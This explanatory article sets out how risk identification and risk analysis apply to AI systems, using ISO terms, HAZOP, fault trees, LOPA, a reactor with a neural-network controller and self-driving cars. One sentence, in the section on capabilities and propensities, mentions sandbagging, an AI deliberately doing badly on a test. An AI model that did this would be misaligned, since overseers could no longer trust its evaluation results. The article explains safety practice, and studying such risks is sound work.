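# Risk identification and risk analysis for AI systems

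## The two stages of risk assessment and the terms they use

Risk assessment means judging, before anything goes wrong, how a system could hurt people and how seriously to take that possibility. Engineers have done it for decades for chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft, and AI developers and regulators now do it for AI systems. In the first stage, risk identification, people find and describe what could go wrong. In the second, risk analysis, they estimate how likely each problem is and how bad it would be. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable is a separate, later step called risk evaluation.

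Identification and analysis can fail independently. A team may list the right accident but get its likelihood wrong by a factor of a hundred, or it may estimate every risk on its list very well but miss the accident that happens. People often claim that missed accidents are the bigger worry for AI, because a learned system gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can look up what it will do in a design drawing. That may be right, but checking it takes fairly exact terms.

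### Hazard, event, harm, likelihood and severity

Most of the terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO publishes its risk vocabulary as ISO 31073, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints that text unchanged.

If a tank holds toxic gas under pressure, the gas is a hazard, which ISO defines as a "source of potential harm". A seal bursting is an event, defined as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". The harm is the injury the gas then causes to the lungs of people nearby. Likelihood is the chance of this happening, and ISO lets people state it as a number or in plain words. Severity is how bad the harm is, which could range from one worker coughing to forty deaths.

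The same terms apply to a chatbot, though they fit slightly less well. The hazard is the model's tendency to endorse delusions. The event is a conversation in which a man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him asks whether he is right, and the model's answer is yes. The harm is whatever he or his neighbours suffer as a result.

ISO also has a wider term, risk source, for any element that alone or in combination can give rise to risk, including hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unsolved problems at each stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. It gives high voltage and pathogens as examples of hazards, since these are harmful in themselves, and poor data quality and unclear decision authority as examples of risk sources that are not hazards.

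Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished hazard from risk with the example of the ocean, which is a hazard whoever crosses it. Crossing in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one because the ship is a safeguard. They wrote this as risk = hazard / safeguards. The formula isn't literal arithmetic, but it shows that more safeguards reduce a risk without ever bringing it to zero. They also counted awareness, which risk identification provides, as a safeguard. A driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

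Rating severity requires a separate decision about which outcome to rate, because one hazard can lead to many. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology distinguish the worst-case accident scenario, which is the worst that is physically possible however unlikely, from the worst credible scenario, which is the worst that people find plausible. Physics and past accidents give some idea of which scenarios are plausible for a tank, but for a general-purpose AI model this is often disputed.

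### The order of the stages, and two meanings of risk

Under ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management, an organisation first sets the scope, the context and the criteria, meaning how much risk it will accept. It then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, three steps that ISO 31000 groups together as risk assessment. In the treatment stage that follows, the organisation changes the risk or knowingly accepts it.

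Risk evaluation requires an estimate to compare with a limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator can use those limits only with an estimate in the same units, and analysts can estimate the risk only of accidents that somebody has thought of. Any accident missing from the list is therefore also missing from the final decision. According to a note in the ISO vocabulary, residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, can contain unidentified risk.

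The definition of risk varies between standards. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 2014), which is for people who write safety standards, defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 differ considerably in what they count as a risk. Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot and hopes for ten million subscribers. Under ISO 31000, the chance of getting only four million is a risk, and so is the chance of getting twenty million, since an effect can be positive. Neither is a risk under Guide 51. Harm to a teenager through the chatbot counts directly under Guide 51, but it counts under ISO 31000 only if it affects an objective, such as the company's reputation or a stated goal of user safety. ISO's vocabulary says that objectives relate to the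 needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, so a conscientious organisation can include harm to outsiders in an ISO 31000 assessment, but it has to choose to do so. Ziosi and colleagues take the sequence of stages from ISO 31000 and most of the content from Guide 51, which seems sensible for safety work.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Guide 51's definition leaves open what exactly has a probability and a severity. Kaplan and Garrick had an answer. To ask about the risk of some course of action, they argued, is to ask what can happen, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, a described path from a hazard through events to harm. Write s for the scenario, p for its likelihood and x for the damage. With N scenarios on the list, the risk is the set of triplets

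R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

Identification supplies each scenario (s), and analysis supplies its likelihood (p) and consequence (x). ISO also includes describing potential consequences in identification, but leaves estimating their size to analysis. A scenario that nobody wrote down has no row in the table, so it adds nothing to any total. This has the same effect as giving it a likelihood of zero, even though no one judged it impossible.

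Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. A team lists accidents A, B and C but misses accident D. The damage can be measured in any unit.

| Scenario | Likelihood per year | Damage | Likelihood × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Total for the listed scenarios | | | 0.8 |
| D (omitted) | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

The last column is the expected loss, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives as probability multiplied by consequence. The team reports a total of 0.8 a year, but the true total is 2.8 because the team did not identify D. Refining the estimates for A, B and C would not correct this omission. Even if every likelihood turned out to be double the team's estimate, the total would rise only to 1.6, less than D alone contributes.

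Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to the 0.8 for a different reason. Multiplying likelihood by damage makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance, and they insisted that risk is "probability and consequence", not their product. They preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the likelihood of an accident at least that bad. In the example, leaving out D looks worse on the curve. Including it raises the frequency of accidents with damage of 1,000 or more from 0.0001 a year (once in 10,000 years) to 0.0021 (about once in 480 years), a 21-fold increase. The frequency of accidents of any size only rises from 0.0111 to 0.0131 a year, so someone who checked the assessment against day-to-day experience would notice almost no difference.

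O'Reilly's textbook chapter *The risk analysis process* repeats a saying in the trade, "What you have not identified, you cannot deal with." It also warns that people who do many similar assessments tend to copy the hazard list from the last one, and so miss whatever is special about the current system.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents, had already objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the worry is about the accidents nobody thought of. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors, because an assessment of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a row called "other" for everything not on the list, and estimating its likelihood with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the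 light of evidence. Some evidence is always available, because nothing in the "other" row has happened yet; an accident that had happened would have its own row.

The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have been watching. If unlisted accidents occurred at a rate of 0.003 per plant-year, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in a thousand plant-years, so a clean record that long is decent evidence that the rate is lower. By the same reasoning, two years of service without an accident is evidence only against rates above about 1.5 a year, which is not very reassuring. The "other" row also needs a damage figure. Applying Bayes' theorem to an accident-free record gives an estimate of how often accidents happen, but not of the damage from an accident that nobody has described.

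A popular chatbot gathers experience much faster than a reactor if we count conversations rather than years. But the argument assumes that somebody would notice a new kind of harm. A reactor accident is hard to miss, while the developer may never hear about a bad conversation in someone's home.

Researchers also dispute what p means when data are scarce. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they treated as a degree of belief. Their fuller definition gives each scenario a probability distribution over its frequency, so an analyst can be 90% confident that an accident happens less than once in a thousand years and still show how uncertain the estimate is. They thought analysts have to use probability precisely when data are lacking. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* cites Stirling (2007), who by contrast called risk assessment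 without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. The disagreement is essentially about whether readers will take in the width of the distribution or remember only its central value. This question remains open for AI, where many likelihoods rest on expert judgement.

### Why nobody can measure risk on the model itself

A gauge can measure the pressure in a tank but not the tank's risk, which also depends on who works nearby and how good the alarm is. The gap between what people can measure and what they want to know is wider for a learned system.

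Ziosi and colleagues report that regulators increasingly distinguish between a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to make it, such as breaking into a computer network. A propensity is something it tends to do without being pushed, such as making up facts. An affordance is something a deployment lets the model do, such as running code or sending messages. Capabilities and propensities are mostly properties of the model itself, while whoever deploys the model determines its affordances.

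In an invented example, people ask a chatbot a million questions a year about medicine doses. The model gives a dangerous dose in one answer in 100,000, and one in twenty people who get such an answer act on it. That makes ten dangerous answers a year and one poisoning every two years. If a pharmacist reads every answer and catches 99 errors in 100, there is one poisoning every 200 years. Without the pharmacist, and with a hundred times the usage, there are fifty a year. If the chatbot can order the medicine itself, which is a new affordance, the step at which only one person in twenty acts on a dangerous answer may largely disappear. The model is the same in every case. Of these numbers, a developer can measure only the rate of dangerous answers by testing the model, and even that rate changes with how people phrase their questions.

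Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, make a similar point with tools from disaster research. They break risk down into hazard, exposure (who or what could come to harm) and vulnerability (how susceptible they are). A system that detects skin cancer can kill through one wrong diagnosis, so its risk comes mainly from the hazard. A recommender system on a social network does little damage to any one person but reaches practically every user, so its risk comes mainly from exposure. Social robots in elderly care are mostly harmless and few people use them, but those people are unusually vulnerable. Testing only the software would reveal at most one of the three components.

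Risk identification therefore has to cover deployments and users as well as the model's behavior. For a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and has no single intended use, the list of risks has no natural end. Other companies adapt such models to purposes the developer may not have had in mind. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing new systems to a limited group first and watching what happens, but they note that some risks may appear only at the scale of a whole society. A small trial would miss those risks, and a trial large enough to reveal them is itself dangerous.

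According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and some propensities, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and pay less systematic attention to affordances and the setting of use. The companies' lists of triplets may therefore omit whole groups of scenarios.

Most of the numbers available for risk analysis come from model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. As Ziosi and colleagues put it, evaluations alone cannot express risk, and there is little guidance on how to use their results to estimate likelihood and severity. Tests can also understate what a model can do if testers give it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Many developers avoid the problem of estimating risk by using capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions.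 This approach is workable, but crossing a threshold only shows that a harm is possible, and two deployments on the same side of it can carry very different risks.

### Where the stages overlap

In practice, people often identify and analyse risks in the same meeting and on the same worksheet. Sources also differ on which stage two of the best-known techniques belong to. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "more" or "no" to each part of a design. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) involves listing how each part can fail and what follows. IEC 31010:2019, the IEC's catalogue of assessment techniques, puts both under the heading "Techniques for identifying risk", but Ziosi and colleagues cite the same standard as saying that both are used in identification and analysis. A list of methods from TUHH, the technical university in Hamburg, puts HAZOP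 under identification only and FMEA under identification, analysis and evaluation.

The meaning of *risk analysis* has changed over time. Electropedia's 2013 entry for the term still uses the definition from the 1999 edition of Guide 51, under which risk analysis means using information "to identify hazards and to estimate the risk". This definition makes identification part of analysis, so readers comparing older safety documents with newer ones have to check which meaning each document uses.

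For AI the fullest sorting comes from Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, who reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that want to build AI as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Under identification they put scenario analysis, risk taxonomies and the fishbone method, which works backwards from a risk to its sources. Under analysis they put five techniques:

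- causal mapping, which draws the links between events;
- the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting expert forecasts;
- cross-impact analysis, which asks experts how events affect one another's likelihood;
- bow tie analysis, a diagram of a risk's causes and consequences with the controls on either side;
- system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a search for unsafe control actions among people, software and organisations.

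The paper classifies checklists and risk matrices under evaluation. It lists HAZOP and FMEA under identification, but only in its survey of earlier work. Its own selection excludes techniques that began as tests of hardware reliability.

Koessler and Schuett classify STPA as risk analysis because it examines controls, the mechanisms meant to stop a risk from materialising. That classification is debatable, because STPA can also identify risks. An STPA team reasons backwards from an unwanted event to the ways a control might fail, and any of those may be a scenario that nobody had listed. The Delphi technique also fits both stages. Koessler and Schuett use it to estimate likelihoods, and the Hamburg list has it under identification.

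The triplets offer a practical way to tell the two stages apart. Adding a row to the worksheet is identification, and putting a number or a rating in a row is analysis, whatever the technique is called. The order of the stages is never strict, because people working out how likely one failure is will often discover another.

### Five reasons why AI hazards might be harder to identify

Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI strains techniques "originally developed for bounded, deterministic systems". Their reasons and those of Zanotti and colleagues amount to five claims. A real case can count for or against each claim, depending on whether the list of identified risks omitted the relevant accident or included it with the wrong likelihood.

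1. There is no fixed intended use. An assessment under Guide 51 starts from what a product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, and a general-purpose model is for almost anything. If this is the real difficulty, though, it comes from generality rather than from learning. A learned controller for a single valve has as clear a purpose as a thermostat.

2. There are no parts with separate failure modes. FMEA suits a pump because the seal and the motor each fail in their own ways. A neural network is a mass of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single one of them has a failure of its own to list. On the other hand, the model is seldom the whole system. The filters, permissions and human reviewers around it are parts in the ordinary sense.

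3. People discover the behaviour after training. The designer of a tank knows what will be in it. Zanotti and colleagues note that large language models show abilities in use that nobody could foresee while training them. This makes identification late, which is not the same as impossible: a developer who tests a finished model before release can still find the behaviour in time.

4. The harm depends on deployment. Developers often assess a model early in its life, and many consequences appear only once other companies have built it into products. Ladders and solvents also do harm mainly through the way people use them, so the difference may be one of degree. Ziosi and colleagues themselves class the neglect of affordances and deployment settings as a shortcoming in implementation, which suggests that assessors could do better with the methods they have.

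5. There is little incident history. ISO names historical data as one input to identification, and for AI the record is short. Ziosi and colleagues add that databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, and so may over-represent what drew public attention at the expense of what was most probable or most severe. But a thin record hurts analysis at least as much, because accident counts are also where likelihoods come from. Of the five claims, it is the one that says least about which stage should fail first.

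## A chemical process unit, with and without a learned controller

Chemical plants are among the most conventional subjects of risk assessment, so one makes a useful baseline for the AI cases. In this example, whose plant and numbers are fictitious, two liquids react in a steel vessel and give off heat. Cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel and carries the heat away. A controller reads the temperature and opens or closes a valve on the water line. If the water stops, the mixture heats up, which makes it react faster and release more heat. This runaway reaction can burst the vessel.

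### HAZOP on the coolant line

Feltoe (2013) calls HAZOP probably the most widely used way of identifying hazards in the process industry in *HAZOP failure*. The method dates back to 1964, when engineers at the British company ICI were designing a phenol plant. According to lecture slides by Rausand (2005), the leader of the team that applies the guidewords should have no responsibility for the process under study.

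The team first divides the plant into sections, called nodes. Here the node is the water line from the supply main, through a pump and the control valve, to the jacket. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says a plant can be divided in more than one way. Some companies save time by merging lines and large vessels into "super nodes", but they may miss scenarios by doing so. Primatech expects different divisions to give equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proven this empirically.

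The team then states the design intent, which for this node might be to supply the jacket with 20 cubic metres of water an hour, at no more than 25 °C, whenever the vessel contains reactants. Finally, the team combines guidewords with parameters such as flow to identify deviations, and records what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what would stop it.

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards |
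|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops; valve sticks shut; controller closes valve; supply main fails | Runaway reaction, vessel bursts | High-temperature alarm and operator; relief valve |
| Less flow | Filter clogs; valve sticks half open | Slow overheating, then runaway | Same as for no flow |
| More flow | Valve sticks open; controller opens it too far | Mixture too cold to react; unreacted liquid builds up and may react all at once later | Low-temperature alarm |
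| Reverse flow | Pump stops while pressure in the jacket is higher than in the main | Warm water enters the site's supply | Non-return valve |

The "more flow" row shows why the procedure is worth the tedium. Extra cooling sounds safe, so few people would worry about it without a guideword to prompt them. But a team can raise the right deviation and still miss a cause or consequence, because the guidewords supply only the questions.

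### From the worksheet to a number

A HAZOP worksheet doesn't give likelihoods. To get those, engineers often use a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could produce it. Suppose the event is loss of cooling. The pump stops 0.04 times a year, the valve sticks shut 0.03 times, the controller wrongly closes the valve 0.02 times and the supply main fails 0.01 times. Any one of these failures stops the cooling, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds their frequencies to get 0.1 a year, or once in ten years. If the plant had a standby pump, pump failure would stop the cooling only if both pumps failed. The analyst would then join the two pump failures with an AND gate and multiply the first pump's 0.04 by the probability that the standby doesn't start.

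An event tree runs forwards from the same event and branches at each safeguard. Say the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred:

- The operator restores cooling: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 a year, and nothing much happens.
- The operator fails but the relief valve opens: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099 a year, and the contents vent into a catch tank.
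- Both fail: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, and the vessel bursts.

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified method that follows only the worst branch. The analyst treats each safeguard as a layer with its own probability of failing when needed. The analyst then multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities and compares the result with a target. In this example the result is one burst vessel in 10,000 years.

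For the multiplication to be valid, the 0.01 for the relief valve must be its chance of failing *given that* cooling is lost and the operator has already failed. The analyst can use the valve's ordinary failure rate only if the layers are independent, so that no single cause disables two of them.

### How well this has worked

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries and identifies the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. The study's analysts broke reactor accidents into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities, a procedure that engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

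The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published the study, and in 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

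Two months later a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the study's central estimate implied a chance of a few percent at most that a core would have melted so early. One accident can't refute that estimate, but it fits the Lewis group's complaint. The study did better at identifying risks. Its analysts had listed small leaks of this type and rated them more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that preoccupied regulators. They had paid much less attention to the possibility that operators would misread a situation and turn down a working safeguard.

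Hazard identification failed at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014 while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes how they warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Similar incidents had also already occurred at other Shell sites. The protective devices worked as designed until the reactor gave way, but one of them made matters worse. It closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. A HAZOP team that considered a reaction during warm-up would probably have recorded it as impossible.

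Specialists don't treat Moerdijk as an isolated case. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, a 2012 conference paper, makes the same criticism based on past accidents and blames a "check the box" mentality in the industry.

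It is harder to say how much HAZOP teams miss, because the accidents they foresaw and prevented can't be counted. Leveson describes a comparison of HAZOP and STPA by Jamal and colleagues (2022), which she considers the most scientific so far. An experienced HAZOP team analysed a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal unit before it started up and produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had missed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever another unit, the methanator, shut down. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA to the same design and found the problem with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time.

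That result is striking, but it comes from a single plant where the HAZOP team was already known to have missed something, so the comparison could hardly have favored HAZOP. Leveson also developed STPA, and she says that very few scientific comparisons exist. The study shows that a careful HAZOP with hundreds of findings can miss a serious hazard, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Replacing the controller

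Now suppose the company replaces the controller with a neural network trained on years of plant records. This is plausible, since the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, collected about 250 cases of industrial AI that include the control of industrial processes, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. Suppose the network also triggers the high-temperature alarm, because the old alarm went off too often and the network is better at telling real trouble from noise.

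If the network misjudges the state of the vessel, it may now both close the water valve and fail to raise the alarm, so the operator who was supposed to catch the mistake isn't warned. Under the usual LOPA rule, a layer that isn't independent gets no credit, so the estimated frequency of a burst vessel becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. This is ten times the previous estimate, although no component has become less reliable.

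The LOPA rule is deliberately pessimistic. If the pump stops, the network will probably still raise the alarm, so the operator layer is lost only when the network caused the problem. With the old controller's rate of 0.02 wrong closures a year, the fault tree gives 0.02 × 0.01 for wrong closures plus 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01 for all other causes, a total of 0.00028 a year. But the network may have a different rate. If it wrongly closed the valve 0.2 times a year, the total would be about 0.002, which is worse than the pessimistic figure.

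The loss of independence isn't due to machine learning. An ordinary controller that shared its temperature sensor with the alarm would cause much the same problem, and a competent HAZOP team would find it by asking what drives the alarm. The team can still find everything that matters at the controller's boundary. The network can close the valve, open it too far or move it too late, and it can raise a false alarm or fail to raise a real one. Its sensors can stick or drop out. The hazard stays on the list with the same consequences for the vessel, because the chemistry doesn't depend on why the water stopped.

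The team has trouble applying HAZOP inside the learned controller, because HAZOP examines deviations from a design intent and the network has none below the level of "keep the temperature right". An ordinary controller follows a rule, such as "open the valve 5% further for every degree above 70", so the team can ask what happens if the 5 should have been a 2. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, addresses this problem, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it unchanged. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so there are no individual statements to trace a behaviour back to. Fixes are also hard to separate, because adding data to correct one fault may disturb the network's behaviour somewhere else.

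So the team can write "network closes valve wrongly" but can't say under what conditions it would do so. It might happen on a hot afternoon when the inlet water is at 27 °C and the catalyst is fresh. TR 5469 states that "what is not in the data cannot be learned," and the plant's records may not help much because a well-run plant rarely loses its cooling.

### Why there is no failure rate on file

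The pump's failure rate of 0.04 a year could come from records of many similar pumps. No such records exist for the network, because it is the only one of its kind and retraining it produces a different network. Unlike a pump that fails through wear, the network makes the same mistake every time it gets the same readings. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often those readings occur, which can change with the weather or the supplier.

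Starting from scratch, the company would need about 150 years of operation without a wrong closure to be 95% confident that the network wrongly closes the valve less than 0.02 times a year. Ten identical plants could accumulate that operating time in 15 years, provided that nobody retrained the network in the meantime. Simulation is quicker. However, according to TR 5469, statistical testing gives only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and the interval holds only if the test data resemble the data the network will receive in production.

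The old controller's figure of 0.02 is also doubtful if the controller contains software. Leveson points out that software doesn't wear out or randomly stop. It causes accidents mostly by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation they had misunderstood. Engineers have no well-founded failure rate for that either, so they rely on specifications, code reviews and tests that follow the structure of the program. TR 5469 describes a robust body of knowledge on preventing such faults in ordinary software, but many of those techniques work poorly or not at all on a neural network. By switching, the company loses much of its assurance that the controller is safe, though it had less to begin with than a figure as precise as 0.02 implies.

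### The HSE proposal

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes keeping and extending the old methods. Chambers works in HSE's science division and HSE funded the work, although the slides carry a disclaimer that they don't necessarily reflect HSE policy. The test case is a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory, with a black-box AI making all its steering and speed decisions.

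For HAZOP, Chambers adds guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", which transfer easily to the reactor. "Misinterpretation" might lead a team to ask what happens if the network treats a fouled sensor's low reading as a sign that the vessel has cooled. "Drift" would lead them to ask whether the catalyst could slowly change while the network keeps acting on what it learned from the earlier catalyst. More or less the same thing happened to the people at Moerdijk, so "drift" is also a good guideword for plants without AI.

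The new words still only supply questions. One row of the vehicle worksheet describes the AI failing to respond properly to an arrangement of obstacles it has never seen. This is certainly possible, but the row doesn't specify which arrangement, and it resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category more than an ordinary HAZOP entry.

Chambers also adapts FMECA, which is FMEA with a score for ranking failures. The score multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A vision system that misreads its surroundings and may miss a person scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest on the sheet. An attacker who feeds the vehicle false sensor data has the highest severity rating but scores only 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, just below a planning fault that mainly causes slow or erratic routes, at 7 × 4 × 6 = 168. The formula can rank a severe but rare failure below a milder one for any machine,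 but with AI the frequency ratings are mostly guesses, so the ranking is mostly a guess as well.

In the fault tree for a collision, the basic event "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two branches. One gap in the data could therefore cause faults in both at once, and an analyst who treated the branches as independent would get the wrong answer.

The LOPA worksheet shows how easily this can happen. In one scenario, the vehicle makes a navigation error because of concept drift, meaning that conditions have moved away from what the AI learned. Chambers puts this at 0.1 a year, without a source, and lists four layers:

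| Layer | Probability of failure | Chambers's comment on independence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's internal anomaly detection | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on fatigue and reaction time |
| Separate collision avoidance using laser ranging | 0.01 | Different sensors and algorithm reduce shared failures |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

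Multiplying the figures together gives 0.000001 a year, a tenth of the target of 0.00001. But the anomaly detector gets full credit despite the warning beside it, and without that credit the result only just meets the target. The override and the stop button also both need a person to notice the problem in time. If they are counted as one layer and the detector gets no credit, the result is 0.0001, which misses the target by a factor of ten. Chambers concludes that assessors can't assume protection layers are independent when AI is involved. The worksheet would have been stronger if its arithmetic had reflected this.

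The result is better for a second scenario, in which a person steps into the vehicle's path. The protection layers include conventional laser scanners that force a stop (failure probability 0.01) and physical fencing (0.1). Even with no credit for the AI's anomaly detection, the calculated frequency is 0.000001 a year, which exactly meets the target.

Chambers calls the approach an initial step that could help with simple AI systems. The worksheets are conceptual, and nobody has yet compared them with accidents or with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so it's unclear how many extra hazards the new guidewords would find. *Practical experience of combining HAZOP and LOPA studies*, a 2016 conference paper, describes a company that repeats its reviews every five years, in line with American and European practice, but a network could drift badly in five months. Chambers wants drift detection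 and reviews triggered by changes, but warns that even these can miss some risks that vary over time.

### The ISO/IEC guidance

TR 5469 puts more weight on the AI's role in the plant. At usage level A1, the AI can make automated decisions inside a safety function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs its safety system. At level D, it has no effect on safety functions because engineers have isolated it from them. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I, while Class II needs extra methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods, except at level D. Deep learning models probably fall into Class II or III.

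Under this scheme, a network that sets the valve and drives the alarm is plausibly at level A1. If the company gives the alarm its own sensor and wiring again, the network drops to level C, because its mistakes then affect only how often the alarm and relief valve are needed. This change also restores the operator layer, and it costs much less than 150 years of testing.

TR 5469 also suggests adding a simple non-AI supervisor for protection. For the reactor, it could force the water valve fully open above 80 °C, regardless of the network's output. The engineers would have to set the limit low enough that cooling could still work in time, since a vessel full of hot liquid responds slowly. If they set it very low, the supervisor would do most of the controlling and the company would get little benefit from its network. A second neural network could do the monitoring instead, but then the engineers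 would have to justify its independence from the first.

Under the guidance, developers should also use the HAZOP list to check that the test data cover a wide enough variety of situations that could cause each hazard. This is sensible, but it makes the testing only as complete as the list. TR 5469 recommends real-world tests partly to reveal hazards that the team missed, but acknowledges that these tests aren't always safe. Much of the testing for a vessel that can explode will have to happen in a simulator, which contains only the chemistry that its builders thought to include. For example, a simulator built at Moerdijk before 2014 would presumably have treated ethylbenzene as harmless.

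## Automated driving: unlisted road situations and measured crash rates

A driverless car is probably the learned system that most resembles the reactor. It has one task, the harm it can do is physical, and its developer states in advance the conditions under which it may drive, known as its operational design domain. General-purpose models don't have one, and people dispute whether anybody could write one for them.

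The test cars that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a fairly typical domain. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber limited them to routes it had already mapped, non-highway roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. They could drive in any lighting, including at night. The software could engage only on a mapped route, but the operator in the driver's seat was responsible for making sure the other conditions, such as the weather, were met.

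A domain like this limits where the car goes, but unexpected things can still happen there, such as a loose horse or a bystander directing traffic on a dry, mapped street. Automated driving has a fixed intended use, so it avoids the first of the five suggested difficulties, but the team still can't list every situation the car might encounter.

### Harm with nothing broken

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. Engineers who follow it look for malfunctions, such as brakes that apply themselves. They rate each resulting hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm). The three ratings together determine how rigorously the company has to develop the part.

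This procedure searches for malfunctions, so it misses accidents in which no part malfunctions. For example, a camera can work perfectly while the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, and the car drives into the lorry. ISO published a preliminary version of a second standard, ISO 21448, in 2019 and the full version in 2022 to deal with such cases. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that arises because the function isn't good enough as designed or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The problem is older than machine learning and also affects simple cruise controls whose radar ignores stationary objects.

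ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a red light on a clear day | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd situation nobody thought of, which the car handles well | Area 3: an odd situation nobody thought of, which the car handles badly |

Area 2 is the easier of the two hazardous areas to deal with. Engineers can reproduce low sun on a test track or in a simulator, then improve the software or keep the car off the road at sunset. They can't write a test for anything in area 3, because they don't know what is in it. Instead they look for unexpected hazardous situations by driving long distances on public roads, generating random scenes in simulators and studying accident records. When they find one, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1.

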